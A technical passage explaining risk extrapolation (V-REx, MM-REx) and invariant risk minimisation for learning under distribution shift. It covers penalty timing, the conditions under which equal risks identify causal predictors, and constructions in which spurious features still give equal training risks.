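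In practice the variance between examples leaks into V-REx through sampling noise. Networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and each batch yields only an estimate of each environment's risk. If a batch holds n independent examples from each environment, and the single-example loss in environment e has variance v_e, the noise in the estimated risk has variance v_e/n. Noise makes the estimated risks differ even when the true ones are equal. On average,

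E[estimated variance] = Var(R_1, …, R_m) + (1 − 1/m) · v̄/n,

where v̄ is the mean of the v_e. Stochastic training on V-REx therefore minimises the intended objective plus a penalty on the variance between examples, with a weight of β(1 − 1/m)/n.

v̄ is 0.125 for the colour rule and 0.1875 for the shape rule, so the extra penalty is larger for the shape rule. With 100 examples from each environment in a batch, the expected variance is 0.0031 for the colour rule and 0.0009 for the shape rule. The shape rule has the better expected objective only when β exceeds about 46, instead of 40. With 32 examples from each environment, the threshold rises to about 66. With 12 or fewer, the estimated variance is on average larger for the shape rule, and no value of β gives it the better expected objective.

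Larger batches reduce the bias. One can also remove it by splitting each environment's batch in two, estimating the difference between two environments' risks on each half, and multiplying the two estimates. The noise in the halves is independent, so the product equals the true squared difference on average.

### Memorisation and the timing of the penalty

V-REx, like MM-REx, fails when a network memorises its training data. The measured risks are then all nearly zero, so their variance is too, and no value of β can rule out memorisation.

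Krueger and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM, recording the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties but leaving them out of the loss. Given enough training time, both penalties fell to very small values as the network fitted the training sets almost perfectly.

The penalty's effect on the network fades even faster than one would expect from its value. Its gradient is (2β/m) Σ_e (R_e − R̄)∇R_e, and in a network that has memorised its data, both the differences between the risks and the gradients of the risks are small. If the two training risks are 0.002 and 0.001, the weights on the environments at β = 40 are 0.52 and 0.48, close to the equal weights of ERM. A much larger β would make the weights unequal again, but they would multiply gradients that are close to zero. The standard-deviation penalty divides the differences by s, so the weights can stay unequal when the differences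 are small, but the gradients they multiply are still close to zero.

According to Krueger and colleagues, applying a strong penalty from the start, before the network has found predictive features, pushes it towards giving the same output for every image and impedes further learning. In Colored MNIST, such a constant predictor incurs no variance penalty, because the classes are balanced in both environments and its risks are therefore equal.

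The researchers therefore trained with a small penalty at first, then raised it abruptly and lowered the learning rate in proportion. On Colored MNIST, raising the penalty after about 100 epochs worked best. A more gradual exponential schedule did significantly worse, although its accuracy stayed above 50%. During the first stage the network relied on colour, with accuracies of about 85% in training and 15% at test. But its accuracy on grey copies of the images was improving, so it was also learning shape features, and the larger penalty could later make it rely on those instead.

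Krueger and colleagues suggest using signs of overfitting to decide when to raise the penalty, without looking at the test environment. They held out a validation set in which colour agreed with the label 85% of the time, the average rate in training. Test accuracy was highest when they raised the penalty just as the gap between training and validation accuracy began to widen. Memorisation is easy to detect in Colored MNIST because no rule based on shape and colour can be right on more than 85% of the pooled training examples. The ERM networks in their main comparison reached 87.4% training accuracy, so they had begun to memorise.

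Krueger and colleagues present this timing rule as a hypothesis. They developed it from Colored MNIST runs and use the same runs as evidence for it, so they call for tests on other tasks. The rule also requires the network to learn stable features before it memorises many examples, and a data set may not leave much time between the two. Users of V-REx have to choose the timing of the penalty along with other settings, and the results are sensitive to those choices.

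### How a spurious feature grows under the penalty

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, examine whether the penalty stops a network from acquiring a spurious feature or only weakens the feature afterwards. They use a method from Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how order such as magnetisation appears when a material cools past a critical temperature. The theory expands the energy in low powers of the amount of order. The term with the lowest power determines whether order appears, and the next term limits how strong it becomes. Wang and colleagues expand the training objective in the same way around a network that does not yet use the feature.

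Their basic model predicts the label as bX, where X is a single feature and the coefficient b = wθ is the product of two trained parameters, as in a network with two layers. With half the squared error as the loss, the risk in environment e is

R_e = R_e⁰ − c_e b + ½ q_e b².

Here R_e⁰ is the null risk, the risk of a model that ignores the feature. The number c_e = E_e[XY] measures how strongly the feature goes with the label, and q_e = E_e[X²] measures its size. The objective also includes weight decay, a cost of (μ/2)(w² + θ²) that pulls both parameters towards zero. Without a V-REx penalty, the feature grows from zero if the mean of the c_e, written c̄, is larger than μ. (This takes c̄ to be positive.)

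If the null risks are equal, the leading term in the variance of the risks is Var(c_e)b² = Var(c_e)w²θ². This term is fourth order in the parameters, while the benefit of using the feature, c̄wθ, and the weight decay penalty are second order. When w and θ are tiny, the variance penalty is therefore negligible compared with both, whatever the value of β. So V-REx doesn't change the condition for acquiring the feature or the rate at which the feature first grows.

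Once the feature has grown, the penalty shrinks it. If q_e has the same value q in every environment, the coefficient settles at

b = (c̄ − μ)/(q + 2β · Var(c_e)).

This falls towards zero as β grows but never reaches it. The formula also explains why the colour weight declines slowly in the two-bit example. With the shape weight held at 0.5 and no weight decay, c_e is 0.45 in one environment and 0.60 in the other, so the colour weight is 0.525/(1 + 0.01125β), or 0.043 at β = 1,000.

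The same expansion shows why penalties on the absolute difference or the standard deviation behave differently. The standard deviation of the risks is approximately |b| times the standard deviation of the c_e. This is second order in the parameters, so a penalty on it competes directly with the benefit of the feature. The penalty keeps the feature at zero once λ is at least (c̄ − μ) divided by the standard deviation of the c_e. In the two-bit example this threshold is 0.525/0.075 = 7, the value found earlier.

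When the null risks are unequal, for example because some environments have noisier labels, the variance contains the second-order term −2Cov(R_e⁰, c_e)b. This term changes the feature's effective benefit from c̄ to c̄ + 2β · Cov(R_e⁰, c_e). If the feature is most predictive where the null risk is lowest, the covariance is negative, and a suitable β can prevent the feature from growing. If it is most predictive where the null risk is highest, the penalty promotes its growth, even if the feature is spurious, because using it lowers the highest risk most and so brings the risks closer together.

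The model leaves out how a network builds its features, so it cannot be used to decide when to raise the penalty. Wang and colleagues deliberately study features that are available from the start, and their formulas describe the end point of training. Krueger and colleagues used networks that had to learn to recognise shape from pixels, which may be why a strong penalty early in training did harm in their experiments.

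Controlled tests agree with the predicted pattern. In two-layer linear models with separate stable and spurious features, V-REx gradually reduced reliance on the spurious feature, while penalties with a second-order term eliminated that reliance at a finite strength. Small networks with ReLU units (the most common type of artificial neuron) showed the same qualitative difference. But the strength at which suppression began varied with the network, so the simple formula cannot be used to set β for a deep network.

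Wang and colleagues also ran a test on MNIST digits, adding a bright marker to one corner of some images. They made the marker a good predictor of the label in four training environments and reversed the relation at test time. As in Colored MNIST, 25% of the labels were wrong. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). ERM had a test AUC of 0.215, and V-REx with β = 30,000 raised it to 0.735. V-REx also cut the network's response to the marker to 0.6% of its value under ERM, while the AUC for recognising digits with correct labels hardly changed (0.974 against 0.977).

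The formula helps explain why β had to be so large. The marker's relation to the label varied little between the training environments. The variance of c_e was only 0.0009, so even β = 30,000 gives 2β · Var(c_e) = 54. The test was also favourable to V-REx, because all four environments held the same digit images with the same wrong labels, so a model that ignored the marker had exactly equal training risks.

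## When equal risks identify the causes of the label

In the marker test, a model that ignored the marker had the same risk in all four environments, which helped V-REx remove the model's reliance on the marker. The causal theory of REx also depends on such equal risks. Krueger and colleagues prove that, under three premises, a predictor that satisfies the REx principle is the causal predictor, which computes Y from its direct causes exactly as the structural equation for Y does.

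The first premise is that the inputs X include all the direct causes of Y. The second is that the environments differ only by interventions on X, so the equation for Y (its "mechanism") is the same in every environment. These interventions can still produce concept shift. In Colored MNIST, for example, changing how colour depends on the label changes the probability of the label given the whole image.

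The third premise, homoskedasticity, is that the best possible prediction of Y has the same expected loss at every input. Colored MNIST meets this condition for the shape of the digit, because a quarter of the labels are flipped whichever digit the picture shows. Photographs of animals may not meet it. Suppose the best classifier is wrong on 30% of pictures taken at dusk and 10% of daylight pictures, and dusk pictures make up 20% of one country's data and 50% of another's. Its risks are then 0.14 and 0.20, although the relation between animal and label is the same in both countries.

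The second and third premises together ensure that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. Under the REx principle, only predictors with equal risks are eligible, so the causal predictor would be ineligible if its risks differed, however low they were.

### Three interventions on each variable

Theorem 1 assumes a linear SCM, in which every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise. The model predicts Y with a weighted sum of the inputs, and the loss is squared error. For each input X_j, the environments must include three different interventions of the form do(X_j = x), which fix X_j at x regardless of its causes. If the model satisfies the REx principle across these environments, it gives each direct cause of Y its true weight and every other input a weight of zero.

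The proof is by contradiction. Let δ_j be the true causal weight of X_j minus the model's weight. The model's error is then the sum of all the terms δ_i X_i, plus the noise N_Y in the equation for Y. Suppose that some of the δ's are not zero. Among the inputs with a non-zero δ, pick one, X_j, that does not influence any of the others. Let S be the rest of the error, that is, everything except δ_j X_j. Holding X_j at x leaves S unchanged, because nothing in S lies downstream of X_j. The risk under the intervention is therefore

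R(x) = E[(δ_j x + S)²] = δ_j² x² + 2δ_j E[S] x + E[S²].

This is a quadratic in x, and a quadratic takes any given value at two points at most. Three different values of x therefore cannot all give the same risk unless δ_j is zero, which contradicts the choice of X_j.

With only two interventions, the values of x could be equally far from the minimum of the parabola, on opposite sides. For instance, if S has a mean of zero, do(X_j = 1) and do(X_j = −1) give equal risks no matter how much weight the model wrongly puts on X_j.

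The argument uses only the equality of the risks, not the fact that the chosen predictor has the lowest risk. It also involves only means and mean squares, so this step would work without normally distributed noise.

Krueger and colleagues point out that the required number of environments grows only linearly with the number of inputs. But 100 measured variables would still require 300 environments, each with a single variable held fixed, and for photographs it is hard even to say what the variables would be. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, equal risks rule out the use of colour even though neither of the two training environments holds any variable constant.

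### All interventions at once

Theorem 2 does not assume linearity and applies to any SCM and any type of model. The model now outputs a probability distribution for Y, and the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. The logarithmic loss used to train most classifiers is an example. But the predictor must satisfy the REx principle over all possible interventions on X. Under these conditions, it outputs the distribution given by the mechanism of Y for every input x.

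The proof has two steps. First, the causal predictor's expected loss at a given input x is the same in every environment because the mechanism is fixed, and it is the same at every x because of homoskedasticity. Its risk is therefore the same constant H in every environment, whatever the distribution of inputs. Second, any other predictor g differs from the causal one at some input x. In the environment do(X = x), every example has that input, so the risk of g there is above H. If the risks of g are all equal, they are all above H, so the REx principle selects the causal predictor over g.

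Krueger and colleagues say they intend the theorem only to give insight, since it requires an uncountably infinite set of environments. They add that ERM would not in general recover the mechanism even with this set, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each environment. For example, if almost all the data came from the two training environments of Colored MNIST, ERM would still learn to use colour.

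Here, group DRO also selects the causal predictor, without any negative weights, if it minimises the largest risk over all interventions. The causal predictor's largest risk is H, and every other predictor has a risk above H in some environment. Theorem 2 is therefore no reason to prefer equal risks to a low worst-case risk. Any advantage of equal risks must come from settings with few environments, where the training set may not include the intervention on which a spurious feature fails.

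### Equal average loss and equal distributions

Both theorems build on invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters and colleagues. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) describes the method as testing, for every subset of the inputs, whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments. With 20 inputs there are more than a million subsets. REx instead trains a single model, which can be a deep network, and compares one number per environment, the model's risk.

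Krueger and colleagues describe their theoretical contribution as showing that equal risks can be enough to identify the causes, whereas Peters and colleagues require the whole distribution of the prediction errors to match. Equal risks are a weaker condition, because errors with different distributions can have the same mean square. As an illustration (not a published result), suppose that Y has no causes among the inputs but has two effects, X₂ = Y + N₂ and X₃ = Y + N₃, and that Y, N₂ and N₃ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal predictor always outputs 0 and has a risk of 1. Suppose also that there are three environments, one without intervention, one with do(X₂ = ½) and one with do(X₃ = ½). The predictor that gives both effects a weight of 8/15 has a risk of 0.573 in all three, so it ranks above the causal predictor under the REx principle.

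Comparing whole error distributions would rule out this predictor, because its error Y − Ŷ has a mean of zero without intervention and about −0.27 in each of the other two environments. Adding do(X₂ = −½) and do(X₃ = −½) would not help REx, since the risk here does not depend on the sign of the constant. Adding an intervention that sets either variable to a third value would help, by Theorem 1.

The two methods also have different purposes. Krueger and colleagues want good predictions under shift, and they note that a stable relation can help with this even if it isn't causal. Someone choosing an intervention needs a causal model.

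### A chain of cause, label and effect

The importance of the equal-risk premise is easiest to see in a model with three variables, which Krueger and colleagues analyse in an appendix. A cause X₁ influences Y, and Y influences X₂. With all the causal weights set to 1, the equations are

X₁ = N₁, Y = X₁ + N_Y, X₂ = Y + N₂,

where the noise terms are independent with mean zero and variances σ₁², σ_Y² and σ₂². The model predicts Y by aX₁ + bX₂. Substituting the equations into the prediction error and squaring gives a risk of

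R = (a + b − 1)² σ₁² + (1 − b)² σ_Y² + b² σ₂².

If only σ₂² differs between environments, the risks are equal only when its coefficient b² is zero. The remaining risk is lowest when a = 1, so the REx principle selects the causal predictor, Ŷ = X₁.

If only σ_Y² differs, the risks are equal only when (1 − b)² is zero, so b must be 1. The risk is then lowest at a = 0, so the REx principle selects Ŷ = X₂, which predicts the label entirely from its effect. The error of this anti-causal predictor is N₂, which has the same variance in every environment. The causal predictor's error is N_Y, whose variance differs between environments.

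Suppose that σ₁² and σ₂² are 1 and that σ_Y² is 1 in the first training environment and 4 in the second. The last column of the following table gives the risks in a test environment where σ_Y² is 1 and the noise in X₂ has a variance of 25:

| Predictor | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | First training risk | Second training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| ERM | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 12.8 |
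| Anti-causal (REx) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |

REx does worse here than ERM. ERM already relies too much on X₂, an effect of the label, and penalising differences in risk raises the weight on X₂ from 0.71 to 1. The resulting anti-causal predictor has a higher risk than the ERM predictor in both training environments and about twice its test risk. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' expansion, in which the penalty promotes a spurious feature that is most predictive where the risk without it is highest, as X₂ is here.

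The example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to introduce invariance has this flaw. Predicting Y from X₁ gives risks of 10 and 20 in the two environments, while predicting it from X₂ gives a risk of 1 in both. The REx principle therefore selects the predictor that uses X₂, whose output becomes absurd when someone sets X₂ to a million.

When the noise in both Y and X₂ varies, the outcome depends on which varies more. Let the noise variance of Y rise by A from one environment to the other and that of X₂ by B, with σ₁² unchanged. No choice of weights then makes the risks exactly equal. With a very large β, V-REx makes the difference between the risks as small as possible, which happens at

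b = A / (A + B).

The weight on X₂ is 0.1 if the noise in X₂ increases nine times as much as the noise in Y, and 0.5 if both increase equally. So a small violation of the premise does limited harm, as long as the spurious feature varies much more than the label noise.

In a third case, only σ₁² differs between environments, and the risks are equal exactly when a + b = 1. The lowest-risk predictor that meets this condition gives X₂ a weight of σ_Y² / (σ_Y² + σ₂²), which is ½ if the two noise variances are equal. This is also the ERM solution. So when environments vary only a cause of Y, REx still uses an effect of Y, which is why Theorem 1 requires interventions on every input.

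Invariant causal prediction also assumes that the noise in Y does not change. In the example with label noise of 1 and 4, the distribution of Y changes between the environments whether one conditions on X₁, X₂, both or neither. Given enough data, the method's tests would therefore reject all four subsets, showing that some assumption is false. REx returns the anti-causal predictor with exactly equal training risks, so one cannot detect the problem from those risks.

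IRM avoids the failure in this example because it requires only that the same classifier be optimal in every environment. The best weight for a model that uses X₁ alone is 1 in both environments, however noisy Y is. For a model that uses X₂ alone, the best weight is 2/3 in the first environment and 5/6 in the second. According to Krueger and colleagues, IRM assumes only that the mean of Y given its causes is stable, while REx and invariant causal prediction assume that the whole distribution is stable.

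### Tests with unequal label noise

Krueger and colleagues tested REx on larger linear models of this kind, which Arjovsky and colleagues had designed. In half of the variants the noise in the effects changes between environments, and in the other half the noise in Y does. Some variants also have a hidden confounder (an unobserved common cause), and in some each input is a mixture of causes and effects. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, averaged over seven runs. The last column gives the results for an attempted correction.

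| Noise that varies | Setting | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | All variables observed | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Effects | All variables observed | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Effects | All observed, inputs mixed | Causes | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.919 |
| Effects | Hidden confounder | Causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
| Effects | Hidden confounder | Effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
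| Effects | Hidden confounder, inputs mixed | Causes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.937 |
| Label | All variables observed | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| Label | All variables observed | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |
| Label | All observed, inputs mixed | Causes | 0.039 | 7.765 | 0.860 |

When the noise in the effects varies, REx recovers the weights almost as well as IRM, even with a hidden confounder. The theorems don't cover the case with a hidden confounder, because their first premise is that all the causes of Y are observed. When the noise in Y varies, REx's error in the weights on the effects is 19.15, against 0.10 for IRM. Krueger and colleagues report that REx also performs poorly when the noise in Y varies and there is a hidden confounder.

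The attempted correction subtracts the variance of Y in each environment from that environment's risk before comparing risks, so that an environment with noisier labels does not count against the model. It reduced the two largest errors, but only to about 1, still far worse than IRM. In every variant where the noise in the effects varied, it raised errors from less than 0.01 to between 0.8 and 1.4.

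A likely reason is that the variance of Y includes variation from its causes. In the three-variable example with label noise of 1 and 4, the variance of Y is 2 and 5. Subtracting it gives the causal predictor an adjusted risk of −1 in both environments, so the correction works. But in the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the variance of X₁ also changes, so the variance of Y is 20 and 40 and the causal predictor's adjusted risks are still unequal, at −10 and −20. If the noise in Y is constant and only the variance of X₁ changes, the baseline makes equal risks unequal, which fits the damage in the upper part of the table.

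The right baseline would be the variance of the noise in Y alone. With that baseline, the REx principle selects the causal predictor in both examples. But measuring that noise requires knowing what the causes predict, which the method is supposed to find out.

Another candidate baseline is the lowest risk that any model of the chosen type can reach in the environment. A model's risk minus this baseline is its regret, and *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes minimising the largest regret. Regret does not penalise a model for noise that no model could predict. In the three-variable example, though, using regret does not lead to the causal predictor. The best model in each environment uses the spurious feature X₂ and reaches risks of 0.5 and 0.8, so the causal predictor, which ignores X₂, has regrets of 0.5 and 3.2. Minimising the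 largest regret gives X₂ a weight of 0.68, close to the ERM value, and so does requiring the regrets to be equal.

### Defending or weakening the premises

Krueger and colleagues assume that the mechanism of Y is fixed, and they believe that ruling out interventions on Y is not overly restrictive. They leave to future work a version of REx that would need only a stable mean of Y given its causes. The assumption seems reasonable when the environments differ in background or lighting. It is harder to accept when each environment has its own annotators or measuring instruments, because the error rate of the labels may then differ too. Even a fixed mechanism does not guarantee that the causal predictor has equal risks. In the example with pictures taken at dusk, the mechanism is the same in both countries, but the risks differ because one country has more of the hard pictures.

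Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, weaken the conditions of Theorem 1 in a different way. They treat environments as random draws from a population and minimise a high quantile (the α-quantile) of a model's risk across it. At α = 0.9, for example, they seek the model whose risk stays below the lowest possible value in 90% of environments. In practice they estimate the distribution of risks from the training environments. If they fit a normal distribution, the objective is the mean training risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation, as in the penalty of Xie and colleagues. The multiple grows without limit as α approaches 1.

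Their first result is that, as α approaches 1, the differences between the training risks vanish and the learned predictor approaches a predictor with the lowest risk among those whose training risks are equal. This requires that the model class contain some predictor with equal, finite risks and that the risks be bounded below. The result holds for the normal estimate of the risk distribution, and for a smoothed estimate if the amount of smoothing depends suitably on the spread of the risks.

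Their second result gives conditions under which the causal predictor is the only predictor of this kind. Y must be a linear function of observed inputs plus noise, but the inputs may follow any equations. The model must also be linear, the loss must be squared error, and the causal predictor must have the same risk in every environment. Instead of the three interventions per variable, the result requires that a system of quadratic equations, one for each environment, have zero as its only solution. The unknown is the difference between the causal weights and the model's weights, and it solves the system when the model's risk is the same in every environment and no higher than the causal predictor's. Requiring a single solution therefore comes close to assuming the conclusion that no other linear predictor has equal risks as low as the causal one's.

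One environment without interventions and one intervention environment per variable are enough to satisfy the condition if each intervention adds a constant to its variable or changes the variance of that variable's own noise. Interventions that multiply a variable by a constant must use two different constants for each variable. If the interventions add constants, only the effects of Y need them, and the other inputs only have to vary enough for ordinary regression to separate their influences. The paper also includes a simulation of the three-variable chain with constant noise in Y and a random noise level in X₂. With 1,000 environments, the weights approached 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect as α approached 1.

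Eastwood and colleagues also claim, incorrectly, that a single intervention do(X_j = x) on each variable is enough if there is also an environment without interventions. They present this as an improvement on Theorem 1, but their argument leaves out the correlation between the noise in Y and the inputs that are not held fixed. The earlier example with two effects meets their condition, yet the predictor with weights of 8/15 has a risk of 0.573 in every environment, well below the causal predictor's risk of 1. As they note, one such intervention per variable is enough for the method of Peters and colleagues, which compares whole distributions.

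All of this still relies on the premise that fails in the experiments, that the causal predictor has equal risks across environments. Eastwood and colleagues state that any method that infers causes from equal risks needs this premise, while methods that compare the mean of Y given its causes, such as IRM, do not.

Henzi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, examine the premise of homoskedasticity for models that output a whole distribution for Y. If a model predicts only a single number and the noise in Y has constant variance, predicting the mean of Y under do(X = x) at each x gives the same squared-error risk under every intervention on X, and no other prediction has a lower worst-case risk. They prove that this result does not extend to distributions, because for any sufficiently general class of models, no loss function gives the true distribution of Y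 under do(X = x) the same risk under every intervention.

Under the logarithmic loss, even the true predictive distribution can have different risks in different environments. Suppose that Y = μ(X) + σ(X)ε, where the size of the noise, σ(X), depends on the input and ε always has the same distribution. The risk of the true predictive distribution is then the average of log σ(X) plus a constant. Moving all the inputs to a region with twice as much noise raises this risk by log 2, or about 0.69, although the predictive distribution is still correct. Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming homoskedasticity.

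Equal risks can still be useful if the interventions are restricted. In this model, with the logarithmic loss, the true distribution has the same risk under all interventions that leave the average of log σ(X) unchanged. Henzi and colleagues show more generally that in models of this form, the true distribution can have equal risks and be robust for restricted interventions and certain loss functions. If μ and σ come from a linear model with Gaussian noise, these two properties can also identify the true distribution.

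According to *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025), Henzi and colleagues' estimator adds to ERM a penalty on the variance of the scoring rule across environments. V-REx is a special case. Henzi and colleagues prove that the estimated parameters converge to the true ones as the data grow, for parametric models in which the environments determine those parameters. They also give a rule for choosing the penalty weight and report that the estimator matches or outperforms other robust methods on simulated and single-cell data. Unlike Theorem 2, their theory allows the noise in Y to depend on the inputs, but it still requires the equation for Y to be the same in every environment.

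## How spurious features can also give equal risks

The causal theorems require that the causal predictor has equal risks and that no predictor using spurious features has equal risks that are as low. Each training environment has one risk, so equality across m environments imposes only m − 1 equations, whereas invariance constrains the whole relation between features and label in every environment where the model may be used. A model with thousands of parameters can usually satisfy a few equations in many ways, some of which use spurious features. One such solution was the predictor that gave two effects of the label a weight of 8/15 each.

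Invariance doesn't guarantee equal risks either, as the example of the pictures taken at dusk showed. In a similar case in *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024), V-REx does not learn the invariant predictor.

### A Gaussian model

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives conditions under which spurious features can also give equal risks across training environments. In its model, the label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. The invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ_c and variance σ_c² in each dimension, and this distribution is also the same in every environment. The spurious features have d_e dimensions, with mean yμ_e and variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² can vary between environments. The learner receives a one-to-one function of all the features and has unlimited data from E training environments.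 The goal is to find the optimal invariant predictor, which is the best classifier that uses only the invariant features.

Suppose for now that the function is linear and that both labels are equally common. A simple spurious rule picks a direction u of length 1 in the spurious dimensions and answers with the sign of u·z, where z is the vector of spurious features. Its error rate in environment e is F(−u·μ_e/σ_e), where F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The ratio u·μ_e/σ_e is the rule's strength, that is, how many standard deviations separate each class mean from the decision boundary. Equal error rates require the same strength s in every environment:

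u·μ_e = s·σ_e for all E environments.

These are E linear equations for a direction in d_e dimensions. If E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent, a solution with positive s always exists. Rosenfeld and colleagues use constructions of this kind to derive two corollaries about the variance penalty, both under the same assumptions.

The first corollary also assumes that σ_e² is the same in all the training environments. Under these conditions, some predictor that uses spurious features along with the invariant ones has a lower V-REx objective than the optimal invariant predictor, for every β from zero to infinity. The corollary makes this extra assumption because its construction comes from the paper's analysis of IRM. A direction u satisfies IRM's condition if u·μ_e is proportional to σ_e², while equal risks require u·μ_e to be proportional to σ_e. The two conditions are the same when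 the variances are equal.

The second corollary applies to the error rate (0–1 loss). It allows unequal variances but requires a strong enough spurious combination. Let a = ‖μ_c‖/σ_c be the strength of the invariant features and β₀ the log-odds of the label +1. If s exceeds a + |β₀|/(2a), a predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower objective than the optimal invariant predictor, again for every β. With balanced classes β₀ is zero, so the spurious combination only has to be stronger than the invariant features.

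A small example, constructed for illustration and not taken from published results, shows both corollaries. It has one invariant feature of strength 1 and two spurious features with unit variance, whose means are (3, 0) in the first training environment and (0, 3) in the second. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has a strength of 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 in both environments. The table gives error rates for this direction alone, the invariant feature alone, and the best linear combination of the two.

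| Rule | Training, mean (3, 0) | Training, mean (0, 3) | New, mean (−3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spurious direction only | 1.7% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Both | 1.0% | 1.0% | 93.2% |

Each of the three rules has the same risk in every training environment, so its variance penalty is zero and its V-REx objective is just its error rate. No β makes the invariant rule preferable to either of the others. MM-REx ranks the rules the same way at every λ_min, because its objective for each rule also equals the risk shared across environments.

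The penalty has no effect here on a linear model trained with the logistic loss. By symmetry, ERM gives the two spurious features the same weight, so the ERM solution has equal risks. It also has the lowest mean risk of any linear predictor and incurs no penalty, so V-REx returns it for every value of β. Comparing the training risks would not reveal that the model uses spurious features.

If the spurious features are weaker, with a second mean of (0, 1) instead of (0, 3), the direction with equal strength is (1, 3)/√10, and its error rate of 17.1% is slightly worse than that of the invariant feature. The second corollary no longer applies, but the first does. Combining this direction with the invariant feature gives an error rate of 8.4% in both training environments, so the REx principle still selects a predictor that relies partly on spurious features. In an environment with a mean of (−3,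 0), this predictor is wrong on 47% of examples.

Strong spurious combinations may be common when there are many dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues drew random environment means and computed the largest strength that a spurious combination could have in common across all environments. With unit variance, it was close to √(d_e − E), where d_e is the number of spurious dimensions and E is the number of environments, so each new environment weakens the best spurious rule only a little. They compared this with an invariant strength of √d_c, where d_c is the number of invariant dimensions. The invariant features become stronger only once there are about d_e − d_c environments, which would be about 90 with 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions.

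### Predictors that change their rule away from the training data

A flexible non-linear model can also meet the equal-risk condition by using one rule near the training data and another elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct such a predictor using the fact that almost all samples from a high-dimensional normal distribution lie about σ_e√d_e from its mean. They place a ball with a slightly larger radius around each training mean μ_e, and another around −μ_e for the opposite label. When the spurious features fall inside any of these balls, the predictor ignores them and gives the same answer as the optimal invariant predictor. Outside the balls, it uses all the features, as ERM would.

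Let p be an upper limit on the share of training inputs that fall outside the balls in any environment. Inside the balls, the predictor has the same error rate in every environment. Outside them, its error rate can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its overall error rates in the different environments lie within an interval of width p. Numbers in such an interval have a variance of at most p²/4, so the variance that V-REx penalises cannot exceed this.

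The share p falls exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions. If d_e is 1,000 and the squared radius is 1.5 times σ_e²d_e, Rosenfeld and colleagues' bound puts p below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Even if β were a trillion, the penalty would add less than 10⁻¹⁵ to the objective.

The constructed predictor can also have a lower objective than the invariant one. On training inputs outside the balls, the ERM rule is more accurate because it uses more information. If its error rate there is lower by g, the mean risk falls by about gp, which outweighs a penalty of βp²/4 whenever β is below 4g/p. With g = 0.1 and the value of p above, β would have to exceed roughly 10¹³ before the penalty could outweigh the reduction in mean risk. A finite data set would probably contain no training examples outside the balls, and the two predictors would then be indistinguishable.

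At test time, the predictor can differ from the invariant rule on almost every input. If the mean of the spurious features is far enough from all the training means and their mirror images, nearly all test inputs fall outside the balls, where the predictor follows the ERM rule. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, unit variance and three training environments, a distance of 42 puts more than 99% of test inputs outside. (The paper's proof uses a larger distance because it overstates how far a normal distribution spreads in any one direction.) If the training means were random, with unit variance in each dimension, two of them would typically be about 45 apart, so the predictor would already follow the ERM rule on nearly all inputs from a typical new environment of the same kind.

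Following the ERM rule is harmless when the spurious features still predict the correct label. Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider the case where this relationship is reversed at test time. They assume that the spurious part of the ERM rule is reasonably predictive in every training environment, and that the test mean is a sufficiently strong combination of the training means with the signs reversed. The constructed predictor is then wrong on at least 97.5% of test inputs, minus the small share that still falls inside the balls.

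This result shows that a predictor of this kind can satisfy the objective, but not that gradient descent on a neural network finds one. A predictor that switches rules at the surface of a ball looks contrived, and the networks that Krueger and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST with V-REx kept much of their accuracy in a reversed test environment. The construction does rule out a general guarantee for flexible models based on a small variance of risks.

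A regression test in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the problem extends beyond contrived predictors. The label was sin(X₁) + 1, with no noise, and a second input X₂ was spuriously related to it because each of the two training environments covered only part of the plane. Any network that fitted both training sets had zero risk in both, whatever it predicted elsewhere. Networks trained with V-REx recovered part of the invariant relation when the training inputs were uniformly distributed, but failed badly when they were normally distributed. IRMv1 and the sum of the two penalties gave similar results. Chen and colleagues then applied their own optimiser, which adjusts the weights of the penalties during training, to the average loss and both penalties. It recovered the relation almost perfectly with both input distributions, so the result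 depended heavily on the optimisation method as well as the choice of penalties.

### Where equal risks improve on IRM

Requiring equal risks can also exclude spurious solutions that IRMv1 accepts, as in the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues. They studied IRMv1 in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, where the gradient must be zero in every environment. With squared error, this means that E[(f − Y)f] = 0 in each environment.

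Write the predictor as f = a·(shape) + b·(colour), with bits and labels coded as −1 and +1. Let k be 1 minus twice the error rate of shape, and let c be the same quantity for colour, which changes between environments. The condition then becomes

a² + b² + 2abkc = ka + bc.

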